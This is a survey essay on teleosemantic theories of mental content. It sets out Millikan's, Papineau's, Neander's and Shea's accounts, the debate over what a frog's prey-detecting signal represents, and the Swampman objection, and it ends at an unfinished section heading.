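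An error occurs when the condition doesn't hold, even if the action succeeds. In one of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool of water halfway there. The monkey gets what it wanted, but by luck. The belief was supposed to fit the monkey's behavior to the presence of water in the stream. Because the stream was dry, the belief is false and has not performed its function.

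A belief that is useful *because* it is false is a harder case. Suppose that most people overestimate their social standing, and that this helps them by making them more enterprising. Papineau answers that such a belief has two functions, raising morale and guiding action toward whatever the person wants at the time, and that only the second determines its content. That function still requires the belief to be true. Someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100, confident of being popular, will be disappointed if the belief is false. Papineau's answer seems reasonable, because beliefs in general guide action, while only a few raise morale.

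The objection about background conditions is more serious for Papineau than for Millikan. Having only true beliefs doesn't guarantee success, because success also depends on things like gravity, about which a person may have no beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is unclear how Papineau should change his account to allow for this. Another problem is that some desires are completely new, such as wanting to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, so nobody's ancestors benefited from having them. Papineau could reply that such a desire recombines concepts that got their contents from more basic beliefs and desires, but he would have to explain in detail how this works.

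The theory also applies only to creatures with desires, which many simple animals may lack. Papineau now treats beliefs and desires as a special case of a more general rule. If a consumer whose function is to achieve some end E responds to a state R with behavior B, then R represents the condition that ensures B will lead to E.

### Starting from causes

Neander looks instead at what the producer was selected to respond to. Suppose red things cause the visual system to enter a state, RED, and selection favored the system partly for responding this way. RED then represents that something red is present. When several causes lie along the chain from the object to the eye, Neander uses an additional rule to choose among them. RED misrepresents when something else causes it, as when a color-contrast illusion makes a gray patch look red.

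Neither hungry leopards nor oxygen is a problem for this theory. If a leopard's hunger never made any difference to the monkeys' visual systems, those systems can't have been selected for responding to it, and the same reasoning applies to oxygen. But the theory requires a causal connection that Millikan's and Papineau's theories do not, and this limits what it can explain. For example, a thought about tomorrow can't be caused by tomorrow. Neander proposes the theory only for sensory perception, so this is not a counterexample, but most of our thoughts then need some other explanation. There may be a problem within perception too. Ganson argues that we see how far away things are partly by using cues that correlate with distance but aren't caused by it.

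Withrington combines Millikan's approach with Neander's. On this view, a signal can only represent something that consumers needed in order to benefit and that also caused producers to give the signal on the occasions that mattered for selection. If several things meet both conditions, the signal represents the one most important to the benefit. The leopard call then means that there is a leopard, because leopards cause the call and their hunger does not. This agrees with how biologists describe the calls, which is a good reason to prefer the combined view for simple signals. The view does not explain how thoughts can be about tomorrow, since it still requires the thing represented to be a cause.

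### Parts that explain success

In some brains, the parts may be too interconnected to tell producers from consumers. Shea's 2018 theory doesn't require that distinction. It starts with what the whole system achieves and has three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes.

Shea first requires the outcome to be robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to different inputs and in a range of circumstances. If a plant closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, the outcome isn't robust, but it would be barely robust if the plant also closed them when the light changed. The outcome must also be stabilized, meaning that natural selection, learning or a contribution to the organism's own survival helps to explain why the system produces it. Shea allows deliberate design as an alternative. Finally, the system must achieve the outcome through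 inner parts that stand in exploitable relations to relevant features of the world. One such relation is correlation, which is much weaker than Dretske's indication because a state only has to change the probability of what it correlates with, not make it certain. Another is a correspondence of structure, like that between distances on a map and distances on the ground.

In a simplified version of one of Shea's examples, a small device moves along a track. It has an inner register, r, that varies with its position, and another, t, that sets a target. The device subtracts r from t, and the result drives its wheels until the difference is zero. At first t changes at random, but when the device happens to reach a charger, recharging fixes t at its current value. From then on, the device returns to the charger from wherever it starts. So the outcome is robust, and a simple kind of learning has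 stabilized it. The device succeeds because r correlates with its own position and t with the charger's, so r and t represent those positions.

If the charger is at position 10 and a fault makes r too high by 2, the device will stop at position 8, where r has the value 10. It fails to reach the charger because r misrepresents the device's position. For Shea, the point of attributing contents to the parts of a system is that correct representations explain the system's successes and incorrect ones explain its failures.

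Some critics think Shea's conditions are too weak and would count too many systems as having representations. For example, responding to light as well as temperature doesn't seem to bring the plant much closer to having a mind, though the other two conditions may still rule it out. Because Shea, like Millikan and Papineau, bases content on what explains success, his theory may also have trouble with the example of the hungry leopard.

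## Which content a state has: the frog and the problem of indeterminacy

The hungry leopard is one case of a more general problem. A state's history may fit several rival contents equally well, and so not determine which one the state has. Philosophers call this indeterminacy, and most of the argument about it concerns a frog that snaps at flies. Indeterminacy threatens the main achievement of teleosemantics, its explanation of error. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet is mistaken if its visual signal means *fly* but not if it means *small dark moving thing*, and the signal's history may fit both.

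### What frogs and toads respond to

The example comes from a neuroscience paper, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959). Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues chose the frog partly because its eyes don't move to follow prey and have fairly simple connections to its brain. A frog hunts by sight but seems to ignore anything that keeps still, and it will starve surrounded by motionless food. It will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a dangled bit of meat.

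Earlier researchers had mostly tested frogs' eyes with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues wanted to use things that a frog might eat or flee from, as well as geometrical shapes. They recorded from single fibers of the optic nerve while the frog faced the inside of an aluminum hemisphere 14 inches across. They attached a small magnet to each object and moved the object around the inner surface with a larger magnet on the outside.

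They found four groups of fibers, which respond to lasting contrast, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming. The convexity detectors made the frog famous. Such a fiber responds when a small dark object enters the part of the scene it covers, and responds more if the movement is jerky than if it is smooth. It does not respond to changes in the general lighting or to a large dark square that enters edge first, but it responds well if a corner of the square comes first. In one test the experimenters waved a color photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, and the fiber did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but stopped responding when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

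Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibers "bug perceivers". But their frogs lay still, so the recordings show what the fibers respond to, not what makes a frog snap. The experiment also didn't distinguish bugs from other small dark things that move like bugs. The same fibers can be described as "convexity detectors" or "bug perceivers", and these descriptions correspond roughly to the two contents that philosophers have argued about since.

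Jörg-Peter Ewert's later experiments on toads, which Neander discusses at length, connected vision with behavior. Ewert put a toad in a glass cylinder, moved strips of cardboard around it and counted how often it turned toward them. The toad turned more often toward longer strips when they moved lengthwise, like a worm, but less often when they stood upright and moved sideways. Ewert also found cells in the toad's midbrain with much the same preference. Damage to a neighboring part of the thalamus removes the preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories, a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even its own limbs.

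Real frogs are more complicated than the philosophers' frog, in which one kind of sight triggers one kind of snap. They use several visual cues and adjust the strike to the prey's distance and angle. But Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, points out that apart from simple habituation, frogs can't learn new ways of telling prey from other things.

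### Three sources of indeterminacy

Fodor imagines that in the frog's surroundings every fly is a small dark moving thing, and nothing else is. Detecting small dark moving things therefore helped ancestral frogs exactly as much as detecting flies did, so we can describe the detector's function either way. Fodor objects that if the content depends on which description we choose, nobody has naturalized it.

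This problem arises even if the two properties don't always occur together. Suppose an ancestral frog's signal occurs 100 times. On 80 occasions the frog catches a fly, which adds 5 units to its fitness (its success in surviving and reproducing), and on 20 it swallows a useless speck, which subtracts 1 unit. If we call the signal a fly detector, it has 80 successes and 20 false alarms, and contributes 80 × 5 − 20 × 1 = 380 units. If we call it a detector of small dark moving things, it has 100 successes and no false alarms, but each success adds an average of 3.8 units, so the total is again 380. We therefore can't use the total to decide which label is right. Martínez proves a general version of this result in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, for an imaginary creature that grabs orange round things, most of which are peaches.

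History still rules out many candidate contents. Pellets may sometimes have set off the frog's signal in the past, but swallowing one never helped a frog, so the signal doesn't mean *fly or pellet*. In this respect teleosemantics does better than the crude causal theory, which includes every cause of a signal in its content.

Sober's distinction does not settle whether selection favored the frog's detector for finding flies or for finding dark specks. Selection favored hearts for pumping and not for thumping because thumping did nothing for the animal. But the fly helped the frog both by being small, dark and moving, which set off the signal, and by being nutritious, which made the snap worthwhile.

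Neander illustrates this kind of indeterminacy with antelopes. Suppose selection favored an altered form of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. It increased the antelopes' oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground, where the summer pasture was richer. Better food made them healthier, and they left more offspring. Selection favored the new hemoglobin for all of these effects, because each one led to the next. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them. Catching them fed the frog, which helped it reproduce. The indeterminacy would remain even in a place where many small dark moving things were inedible.

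Neander calls the contents near the beginning of such a chain "low" and those near the end "high". In the example above, a signal with the low content *small dark moving thing* is true on all 100 occasions, but a true signal is worth only 3.8 units. With the higher content *fly*, the signal is true on only 80 occasions, but a true signal is worth 5 units.

Dretske's magnetic bacteria raise a problem about whether a state represents something nearby or something more distant. Some ocean bacteria need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull toward magnetic north, which directs them down to sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. But they indicate this only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, so selection for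 one was also selection for the other. If their function is to indicate the local field, the bacteria haven't made a mistake, because the bar magnet really does change that field.

It may not matter much whether bacteria represent anything, but the same problem arises for human vision. When you see a chair, your visual system responds to it by responding to the light it reflects, and to that light by responding to the pattern it makes on your retina. Yet you see the chair, rather than the light or the pattern, which is why you might walk over and sit on it. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. If cells represent whatever they carry information about, these cells represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a detail of some texture, all at once.

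Dretske considered a bacterium with a second way of detecting oxygen-free water, such as a light sensor. The second sensor doesn't settle what the bacterium's state represents, because the state might then mean *magnetic north or dim light*. Dretske therefore required that the creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, so that there is no fixed list of nearby causes for the state to represent. But on this proposal, perception that doesn't depend on learning could never be mistaken, which seems wrong, and Dretske later dropped learning as a general requirement. The proposal may fail even for creatures that do learn, because, as Peter Schulte suggested to Bergman, one could say that the state's content changes whenever the list of causes changes.

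### Getting past the retina

Millikan answers the problem of distance by holding that the frog's state represents food. The frog's prey-catching system succeeded because there was food where the tongue went. Light and retinal images don't explain that success, because they don't feed the frog. By the same reasoning, if the bacterium's magnets represent anything, they represent the direction of oxygen-free water, and the bar magnet causes them to misrepresent it.

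Neander can't give this answer, because she bases content on what a perceptual system was selected to respond to, and the frog's visual system was selected to respond to the pattern of light as well as to the thing reflecting it. She therefore adds a rule about means and ends. Suppose a system was selected for producing a state R in response to a distant item C and also to a nearer item in the same causal chain. R represents C and not the nearer item if the system was selected for responding to the nearer item *because* that was a means of responding to C, and not the other way around.

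The frog responded to the small dark thing by responding to the light, and not the other way round, so the signal represents the small dark thing.

Responding to small dark things was in turn a means of getting food, but Neander's rule doesn't make food the content, because it chooses only among things that the system responds to. The frog's visual system doesn't respond to food as such, just as a vervet's doesn't respond to a leopard's hunger. If we remove the nutrients from a fly without changing its appearance, the signal will be the same.

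According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga doubt that the rule is consistent with Neander's basic idea. Schulte thinks the rule is consistent but gives the wrong contents in some imaginary cases, and perhaps in real cases of smell. Millikan's solution to this problem seems better, because it follows from her account of content and needs no extra rule.

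### Five answers about the frog

Even if the frog's signal represents something beyond the retina, its content could be low-level, such as a moving speck, or high-level, such as food. In 1991 Millikan wrote that the signal means frog food, because the systems that use it need food and nothing else about the fly matters to them. Neander's theory implies that the signal means something small, dark and moving.

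Neander argues that nothing is wrong with a frog that snaps at a pellet, since its visual system is doing what it evolved to do. It therefore seems odd to say that the system has made an error. People often make mistakes without malfunctioning, but Neander attributes this to learning and inference, which can go wrong even when we reason well. She also appeals to standard theories of vision, on which a visual system represents a thing's surface features before it represents any deeper properties that matter for survival. If the frog's signal means food, its visual system represents a deeper property without first representing the surface features.

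The argument from malfunction isn't conclusive, because a representation can be false without any malfunction. For example, a honeybee's dance can be false because somebody has moved the food. Neander's appeal to vision science is stronger, but it applies only to what the visual system represents. A later state that directs the frog's tongue might still represent food.

Nicholas Agar combines the candidate contents, proposing that the signal means small, dark, moving frog food. But if the content includes every property that contributed to selection, it must also include being free of poison and being within reach. Adding all such properties produces a content that no biologist would recognize.

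Martínez suggests that we look instead at why the low and high properties go together. Flies are small, dark and nutritious, and these properties stay together from one generation to the next because flies produce more flies. Some philosophers hold that a natural kind just is a cluster of properties held together by such a mechanism. Martínez starts with the properties that explain why the detector was selected, finds the most specialized mechanism that keeps them together, and then adds any other properties that mechanism maintains. The result is the kind *fly*, which is what the signal means.

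Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, objects that this procedure doesn't exclude the pattern of light on the retina as the content, since that pattern also occurs with flies. It also leaves unclear how a simple creature could represent redness, since red things are not a natural kind. Artiga instead uses Millikan's theory to provide a set of candidates, and takes the content to be the candidate that best explains why the others occur together. Being a fly explains why something is small, winged and nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious. Likewise, when honeybees collect water to cool the hive, their states represent water, because being water explains why what they collect is liquid and cools things as it evaporates.

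The table applies the five views to three cases, assuming for simplicity that the frog's ancestors ate only flies. In the last case, a fault in the nervous system sets off the signal when a large, pale, edible moth is in front of the frog.

| View | The signal means that there is… | Moving lead pellet | Dark scrap of meat on a moving string | Large pale moth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan (1991) | frog food | False | True | True |
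| Neander | something small, dark and moving | True | True | False |
| Agar | small, dark, moving frog food | False | True | False |
| Martínez | a fly | False | False | False |
| Artiga | a fly | False | False | False |

Every view allows for error, even Neander's, on which the frog that snaps at an experimenter's hand is a real example. But the views disagree about which signals are errors, and no experiment on frogs seems able to settle this, because the views agree about what frogs do.

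The simplifying assumption helps the last two views. Real frogs eat many kinds of animals, and being a fly can't explain why a beetle is nutritious. Artiga discusses this problem using dragonflies, which eat mosquitoes, aphids, leafhoppers and other insects. On Artiga's account, the dragonfly's state represents something like *a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper*, and so on. Artiga thinks *bug* would be a fair approximation. This content seems less natural than *food* or *prey*, which is what all these animals are to a dragonfly.

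### The kimu and the infected fly

Paul Pietroski argues against high contents with a story about the kimu, imaginary creatures that see no colors until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These mutants enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the kimu on the hill escape them.

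Pietroski thinks it is obvious that B represents red and that the kimu climb because they want to see something red. But the climbing succeeded because there were no snorf at the top, so Millikan's theory implies that B means there are no snorf that way, and that nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Yet a kimu may never have met a snorf and might not recognize one. It would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

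Millikan accepts the consequence, arguing that a state need not represent what causes it. A tortoise, for example, can presumably think that there is food in some direction, although it can't see that a plant is nutritious. Price adds that avoiding snorfs is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red, so the content Millikan assigns makes better sense of the behavior.

Neither reply is fully convincing. Millikan's example shows that a creature can represent something it can't directly see, but not that the kimu do. A wish to see the sunrise also seems a good reason to climb a hill. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, because the kimu's visual system was selected to respond to red and has never responded to the absence of snorf.

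The objection about hungry leopards, that Millikan's contents are too specific, also applies to the frog. Catching a fly did not help an ancestral frog if the fly carried a deadly infection or a crow was standing nearby, so Millikan's theory seems to imply that the signal means *uninfected food with no crow near it*. Neander makes the same point about male hoverflies, which chase passing females. Ancestral chases led to offspring only when the female was fertile and survived to lay her eggs. On Millikan's theory, then, a male apparently misrepresents a female that a bat is about to eat.

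Millikan replies that the male hoverfly isn't sensitive to signs of fertility. Martínez argues that the male's signal still correlates with fertile females. Suppose 1,000 small things fly past a male, including 100 male hoverflies and 100 females, of which 90 are fertile. His signal occurs for all the females, none of the males and 100 other things. The chance that a passing thing is a fertile female is 9 percent overall, but 45 percent when the signal occurs. The signal therefore carries information about fertile females, even though the male can't tell them from infertile ones.

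On Millikan's stricter test, the signal carries information about whether a hoverfly is female but not about whether a female is fertile. The signal raises the chance that a hoverfly is female, but among females the chance of fertility is 90 percent with or without it. Martínez asks why we should make the first comparison among all hoverflies and the second only among females. Among all hoverflies, the signal also raises the chance of a fertile female, from 45 to 90 percent.

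A defender of Millikan could answer that we should add a property to the content only if the signal carries more information about it than the properties already included do. That would exclude fertility, but it would also seem to exclude food from the content of the frog's signal, because among small dark moving things the signal doesn't raise the chance that one is edible. A test strict enough to exclude the infection and the crow may therefore leave Millikan with Neander's view of the frog.

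Papineau's more recent theory limits the content to what the consumer needs for the task it performs on its own, which in the frog's case is catching flying insects. Bergman objects that no other system in the frog is responsible for avoiding poisonous insects. If so, it is unclear why the task isn't catching *non-poisonous* ones.

### Asymmetric dependence and the frog

Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence does not appeal to functions or history. It says that when several kinds of thing cause a state, the other causal links depend on the link between the state and what it means. Flies and pellets set off the frog's signal only because they are small, dark and moving. If frogs stopped responding to small dark moving things, they would stop responding to flies too. But if flies became large and pale, frogs would ignore them and still respond to other small dark moving things. So the signal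 means *small dark moving thing*, as it does on Neander's view.

The same reasoning seems to imply that the frog's state represents an image on the retina. Frogs respond to small dark things only because these produce a certain retinal image, so the state's link to the things depends on its link to the image. Fodor can't use Neander's rule about means and ends to avoid this result, because the rule relies on what selection favored. He could say that a person recognizes flies in indefinitely many ways, so that no single image is basic, but this isn't true of the frog.

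The main difficulty is still the one Cummins raised about mice and shrews, because something has to explain why one link depends on another. The frog's evolution to catch flies could explain why the link from flies is the basic one, but that explanation would be a return to teleosemantics.

### Could the answer be that there is no single content?

Some philosophers doubt that the frog's signal needs a single content. Dennett regards the indeterminacy as harmless. Papineau once thought that creatures without beliefs and desires have no determinate contents, though he has since changed his mind. In *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024), Millikan complains that the enormous literature on this example has spread a simplistic picture of teleosemantics, and she questions the assumption that the theory's plausibility depends on a determinate answer about the frog.

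Bergman makes the most detailed case for tolerating indeterminacy. The word "bald" has no precise boundary, yet we use it successfully because it clearly doesn't apply to someone with a full head of hair. The frog's signal is also indeterminate only within limits. It may mean *speck*, *fly* or *food*, but it doesn't mean *pellet* or *distant helicopter*. A frog that understood language could still use an equally indeterminate sentence to aim its tongue.

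Bergman also argues from philosophers' failure to agree on a theory, or even on which answer a good theory should give. Some want the content to explain the frog's behavior, which favors *food*. Others want it to reflect what the frog can tell apart, which favors *speck*. Bergman thinks the best explanation for this disagreement is that the signal has several contents, each with its own standard of correctness.

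Disagreement alone is weak evidence for this, since philosophers disagree about many questions that presumably have answers. The case is stronger here because the parties largely agree about what sets off the frog's signal, what the signal makes the frog do, and why this helped its ancestors. It is hard to see what further fact could make one of these conditions the content and the others not.

Bergman (2024), *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, no longer uses the comparison with vagueness in the same way, because Bergman now thinks vagueness is probably a different phenomenon. On this account, correctness depends on how far, and in which respects, a signal resembles the signals that helped the frog's ancestors. When the frog snaps at a pellet, its signal is correct in one respect, because there is a dark speck, and incorrect in another, because there is no food. Error is therefore still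 possible. But we usually think of truth as all or nothing, so Bergman has to consider separating the correctness of a representation from its truth.

Tolerating indeterminacy would be much less attractive if it spread to human beliefs. Joan's belief is about a cat, and a theory would be seriously flawed if it implied that the belief is equally about a certain furry look. Bergman argues that the frog's signal is indeterminate because it has so few causes and so few uses. Suppose a frog could learn to ignore a dark speck that follows the pop of an air gun. If its signal meant *speck*, we would have to say that the frog had learned to miss specks that were there. It seems better to say that it has learned to recognize food. When a creature can keep learning new signs of the same thing, its state can't easily mean any one of those signs.

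The uses of a belief also help determine its content. The frog's signal leads to one kind of action, so its content can seem to include everything that action needs to succeed. The belief that there is a fly in the room has more varied uses, since it may lead someone to open a window, cover the food or change the subject. These actions don't all need the fly to be edible or uninfected, but they generally need there to be a fly. So the content is whatever condition helps in all the uses of the belief.

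Bergman admits that the argument is somewhat impressionistic. It would also give no reason to choose between two properties that were equally relevant to every use a person made of a belief. But it explains, without adding to the basic theory, why content should become more definite as a creature becomes able to learn and to combine its beliefs. This is enough to show that indeterminacy in frogs needn't spread to most human beliefs.

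Artiga objects that if we accept indeterminate contents for simple signals, we may also have to accept them for many of the states that cognitive science describes in human brains below the level of conscious thought. Some of these states, such as the visual signals that guide a grasping hand, may have few causes and few uses, like the frog's signal. Cognitive scientists usually assign them definite contents, so anyone who accepts indeterminacy has to say whether the scientists have discovered these contents or chosen them for convenience from several that the states really have.

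## Swampman and the claim that history cannot matter

Teleosemanticists disagree about what the frog's signal means, but they all think the answer depends partly on the frog's past. A well-known thought experiment seems to show that they are wrong, because a creature with no past could apparently have thoughts like ours.

### A man with no past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp and seems to recognize Davidson's friends. He greets them in what sounds like English, moves into Davidson's house and appears to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell that he isn't Davidson.

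Davidson argued that Swampman can't recognize Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and can't mean anything by "house", because he never learned the word. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts at all, though he might come to have some after enough time dealing with things in the world. Most people who cite the case today conclude that Swampman does have thoughts.

Davidson's example wasn't the first of its kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories traces such cases back to Christopher Boorse in 1976. In 1984 Millikan imagined that randomly moving molecules happen to form your exact double, and held that the double would have no beliefs, hopes or fears. In 1996 Millikan, in *On Swampkinds*, compared her case with Davidson's. Davidson was concerned with what Swampman lacks as an individual, a life in which he met people and learned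 words. Millikan was more concerned with the evolutionary history that he lacks. An objection to teleosemantics can use either version:

1. When Swampman first appears, he has states with content.
2. He has no history of selection.
3. So a state can have content without a history of selection.

Whether one accepts the second premise depends on one's theory of functions. Swampman has functions from the start on some theories, and he may acquire others as soon as he begins to learn. But on the etiological theory, neither his heart nor anything in his brain has a function when he first appears. The theory's defenders therefore usually attack the first premise or deny that the argument matters.

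The first premise is tempting. Papineau admits that Swampman may be unable to think about particular things he has never encountered, such as Nelson's Column. But it seems odd to deny that he can represent the wetness of the water he is standing in, or the attractions of the dry bank. Teleosemanticists accept that the same physical and chemical processes occur in Swampman's brain as occurred in Davidson's. They deny only that the results are true or false, accurate or inaccurate, in the ordinary sense.

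The premise can also be defended without relying on intuition. Saying that a frog's signal means there is an insect in a certain place lets us predict both when the frog will snap and when the snap will succeed. But the snap succeeds because of where the insect is now and how the frog works now. A frog from the swamp would succeed in the same circumstances, so history seems to add nothing to the explanation. Papineau takes this challenge seriously, and it is harder to answer than the intuition that Swampman must be thinking something.

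### Why the intuition might be wrong

Millikan and Neander both replied in 1996 that Swampman has no contentful states, though it is natural to suppose that he does. One explanation of the mistake is that we are used to inferring functions from appearances, because in nature anything as intricately organized as an eye has come from a long process of selection. We make the same inference about Swampman's eyes and thoughts, although the story rules out selection.

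Millikan and Neander also compare content with water. In 1700 a person could have imagined water that wasn't H2O. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued, and many philosophers accept, that this person would have been imagining something impossible, because being H2O is what makes something water. A different liquid that looked and tasted the same would only resemble water. Similarly, Millikan and Neander can accept that Swampman is possible but deny that a thinking Swampman is possible.

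This comparison doesn't show that history is to content what H2O is to water. Millikan tries to show it with an account of what she calls real kinds. A real kind is a group of things for which generalizing from a few samples works, and works for a good reason. If you dissect one frog, you learn about frogs in general, just as you learn about sulfur from one sample. Samples of sulfur are alike because they share an inner structure, while frogs are alike because their genes are copied from earlier genes and selection weeds out harmful mutations. Humans are a real kind in the same way as frogs. Their genes vary too much for any inner structure to be what makes them human.

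You and Davidson belong to the human species, and Davidson and Swampman belong to a very small but real kind defined by their exact inner structure. It doesn't follow that you and Swampman belong to any interesting kind together. Suppose we infer that Swampman probably salivates by reflex because humans generally do and so Davidson probably does. The conclusion is correct, but only because the story makes Swampman a copy of a human. No process connects what humans are generally like with what he is like.

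Swamp-people don't form a kind of their own either. We could change the description of Swampman one molecule at a time until it fitted a starfish or the Eiffel Tower, and each object along the way could have come out of the swamp by the same kind of accident. Millikan argues that a science of the mind therefore can't cover both Swampman and us. He isn't tall or short, strong or weak, since these words compare a person with a group and he has no group. She adds that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, then making soup is as much its function as thinking is.

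The argument about kinds seems too strong. A doctor who knew nothing of the swamp could treat Swampman for appendicitis, and the treatment would work for the same physical reasons as in anyone else. Millikan can answer that the doctor was lucky to be treating a duplicate of a human. But someone who thinks content depends on present structure could reply that luck explains how Swampman came to have appendicitis but is no part of what appendicitis is.

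Millikan has another argument, about which things Swampman's thoughts could refer to. Suppose one of his inner states usually occurs when Davidson's wife is present, but might also occur when he glimpses her sister Elise in the garden. If the state means *Davidson's wife*, the second occurrence is a mistake, but he is disposed to enter it in both cases. To exclude the sister, we have to say which circumstances count, and Millikan asks how anyone could do so without looking at the past. We can't count only circumstances in which the wife looks as she does now, since Swampman could presumably recognize her in a new coat. But if we allow every change in her appearance, we must include a disguise designed to fool him. We also have to decide whether he may use glasses or a telescope, and whether to test his recognition of rabbits at a theme park full of mechanical ones.

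If we consider only normal conditions, we have to say what they are normal for. As with Amos the mouse, that seems to require a history, and Swampman has none. We cannot appeal to conditions that are normal for humans either, because people have different skills. Millikan can tell beeches from elms at some distance, which Putnam could not. What counts as normal for using a concept depends on how a particular person acquired it.

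This second argument is better than the first because it doesn't depend on how we classify Swampman. It raises the problem of Joan's cat again, and anyone who thinks Swampman has beliefs has to solve that problem without mentioning the past. The argument doesn't show that no such solution exists, and Millikan herself presents it partly as a demand for one.

### Caring about swamp-people

In 1997 David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson asked what people care about when they care about beliefs. Suppose that surgeons can replace damaged parts of a brain with silicon implants, restoring patients' ability to form certain beliefs. One night, stray molecules in the laboratory happen to form a perfect copy of an implant, and a surgeon uses it by mistake. It would be absurd for the patient to complain that the implant lacks the right history. But if having beliefs partly consists in having that history,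 the patient seems to have lost something important.

Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), reports that a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would be all right to kill swamp-people for meat. Papineau first thought that they might be conscious even without beliefs, which would be a reason not to kill them. Sundt-Ohlsen replied that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. On the usual view, killing is clearly wrong only when the victim can make plans and form relationships. Swamp-people can't do that if they represent nothing, so teleosemantics seems to put them in the same position as cows.

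Papineau had previously said that a powerful theory could overrule our intuitions about Swampman, but these examples persuaded him that the intuitions are irrelevant. Beliefs have a typical causal role, as functionalists point out. According to teleosemantics, the states that fill this role in the actual world are products of selection. We care about the role, and when we imagine something else filling it, we care about that too. This is compatible with teleosemantics, which is a claim about what actually fills the role.

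Putnam imagined a liquid, XYZ, that resembles water in all everyday respects but has a different chemical composition. Papineau asks us to imagine a traveler dying of thirst who comes to an oasis of XYZ. The traveler would be foolish to refuse a drink, but no chemist would conclude from this that water isn't H2O.

On this view, a teleosemanticist doesn't have to deny that Swampman has beliefs. He has none if "belief" always refers to the kind of state that fills the role in the actual world, but he has as many as Davidson did if the word refers to whatever fills the role in the imaginary world being discussed, or to the role itself. Papineau regarded the choice between these readings as a question about English that matters no more to teleosemantics than the corresponding question about "water" matters to chemistry.

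In 2002 Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson replied that this made teleosemantics little different from a form of functionalism. If anything that fills the belief role in its own world counts as a belief there, then the role is what makes something a belief, and selection is only how beliefs happen to have arisen in our world. In 2021 Kim made a related point about explanation. If being H2O is what it is for something to be water, then nothing could be water without being H2O. Likewise, if a history of selection is part of what it is to be a belief, then no possible creature could have beliefs without that history, so even a merely possible Swampman with beliefs would refute the theory.

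Kim's objection seems right about any theory meant to explain what content is, including teleosemantics. Its defenders can remain neutral about imaginary creatures only by making the weaker claim that all the contentful states around here have been selected. By 2022 Papineau had given up this neutrality. He now holds that "belief" names a kind whose members have a certain history, and that Swampman definitely would not represent anything.

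That brings back Sundt-Ohlsen's question, but Papineau's earlier answer doesn't depend on neutrality. He can still say that the role is what matters morally, and that Swampman has states that fill it. It would then be wrong to eat Swampman even though, strictly speaking, he has no plans. This is an odd position, and it makes content less important than we might have expected.

### Swamp-creatures that really existed

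Papineau conceded in 2001 that real swamp-creatures would threaten teleosemantics. Chemists could perhaps keep their theory simple by dismissing a few molecules of heavy water as not really water, but if much of the stuff in rivers were a different compound, XYZ, it would be false that water is H2O. Likewise, if many swamp-people really existed, it would be false that the states that fill the belief role all have histories of selection.

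Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that many creatures have been like Swampman in having inner states with no history of selection. Representation must have begun somewhere. Suppose that a mutation gives some primitive animal a new inner state, which occurs when a certain kind of thing is nearby and makes the animal respond in a way that helps it survive. The animal has many offspring, which inherit the state and behave exactly as their parent does. According to teleosemantics, the offspring's states can have content because selection has now favored the state for its effects, but the parent's state represents nothing because it has no such history. The same must have happened with every new kind of representation that natural selection has produced.

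One might object that representation must have evolved gradually, so there was no first case. Peters answers that even then there must have been a first state that counted as a representation, however slightly it differed from what came before. That isn't obvious, because a man can go bald without there being a first moment at which he is bald, and a history of selection also builds up by degrees. But this gradualness doesn't rescue teleosemantics entirely, because there were clearly some animals at the start with a useful new state and no relevant history.

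Peters also mentions a puzzle that Graham Macdonald raised in 1989. If the first such state represented nothing, then representing something can't be what helped the animal, so it is unclear how selection could favor representation. The puzzle doesn't seem deep, because what helped the animal was responding in the right way at the right time, and selection can favor that before it counts as representing. According to the etiological theory, the first heart that pumped blood had no function either, but it kept the animal alive.

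The mutants are a smaller problem than a crowd of swamp-people would be. Any lineage contains very few of them compared with the descendants that inherit the new state, so a teleosemanticist can treat them as rare exceptions. They also look much less like thinkers than Swampman does, and it isn't outrageous to say that a worm's newly mutated light sensor doesn't yet represent light. But the theory still has to deny content to some real animals, and a teleosemanticist can't excuse that merely by calling Swampman fictional.

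Sebastián argued in 2017 that we can't be sure a real Swampman will never appear. The laws of nature permit such a creature, and in a large enough universe it may not be very improbable. If teleosemantics could be true only if no such creature existed anywhere, we wouldn't know whether it was true. But one Swampman in a distant galaxy would be like one puddle of XYZ there, which would probably not change chemists' minds about water. By Papineau's standard, only a large population of swamp-people would make the theory false.

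### Whether Swampman feels anything

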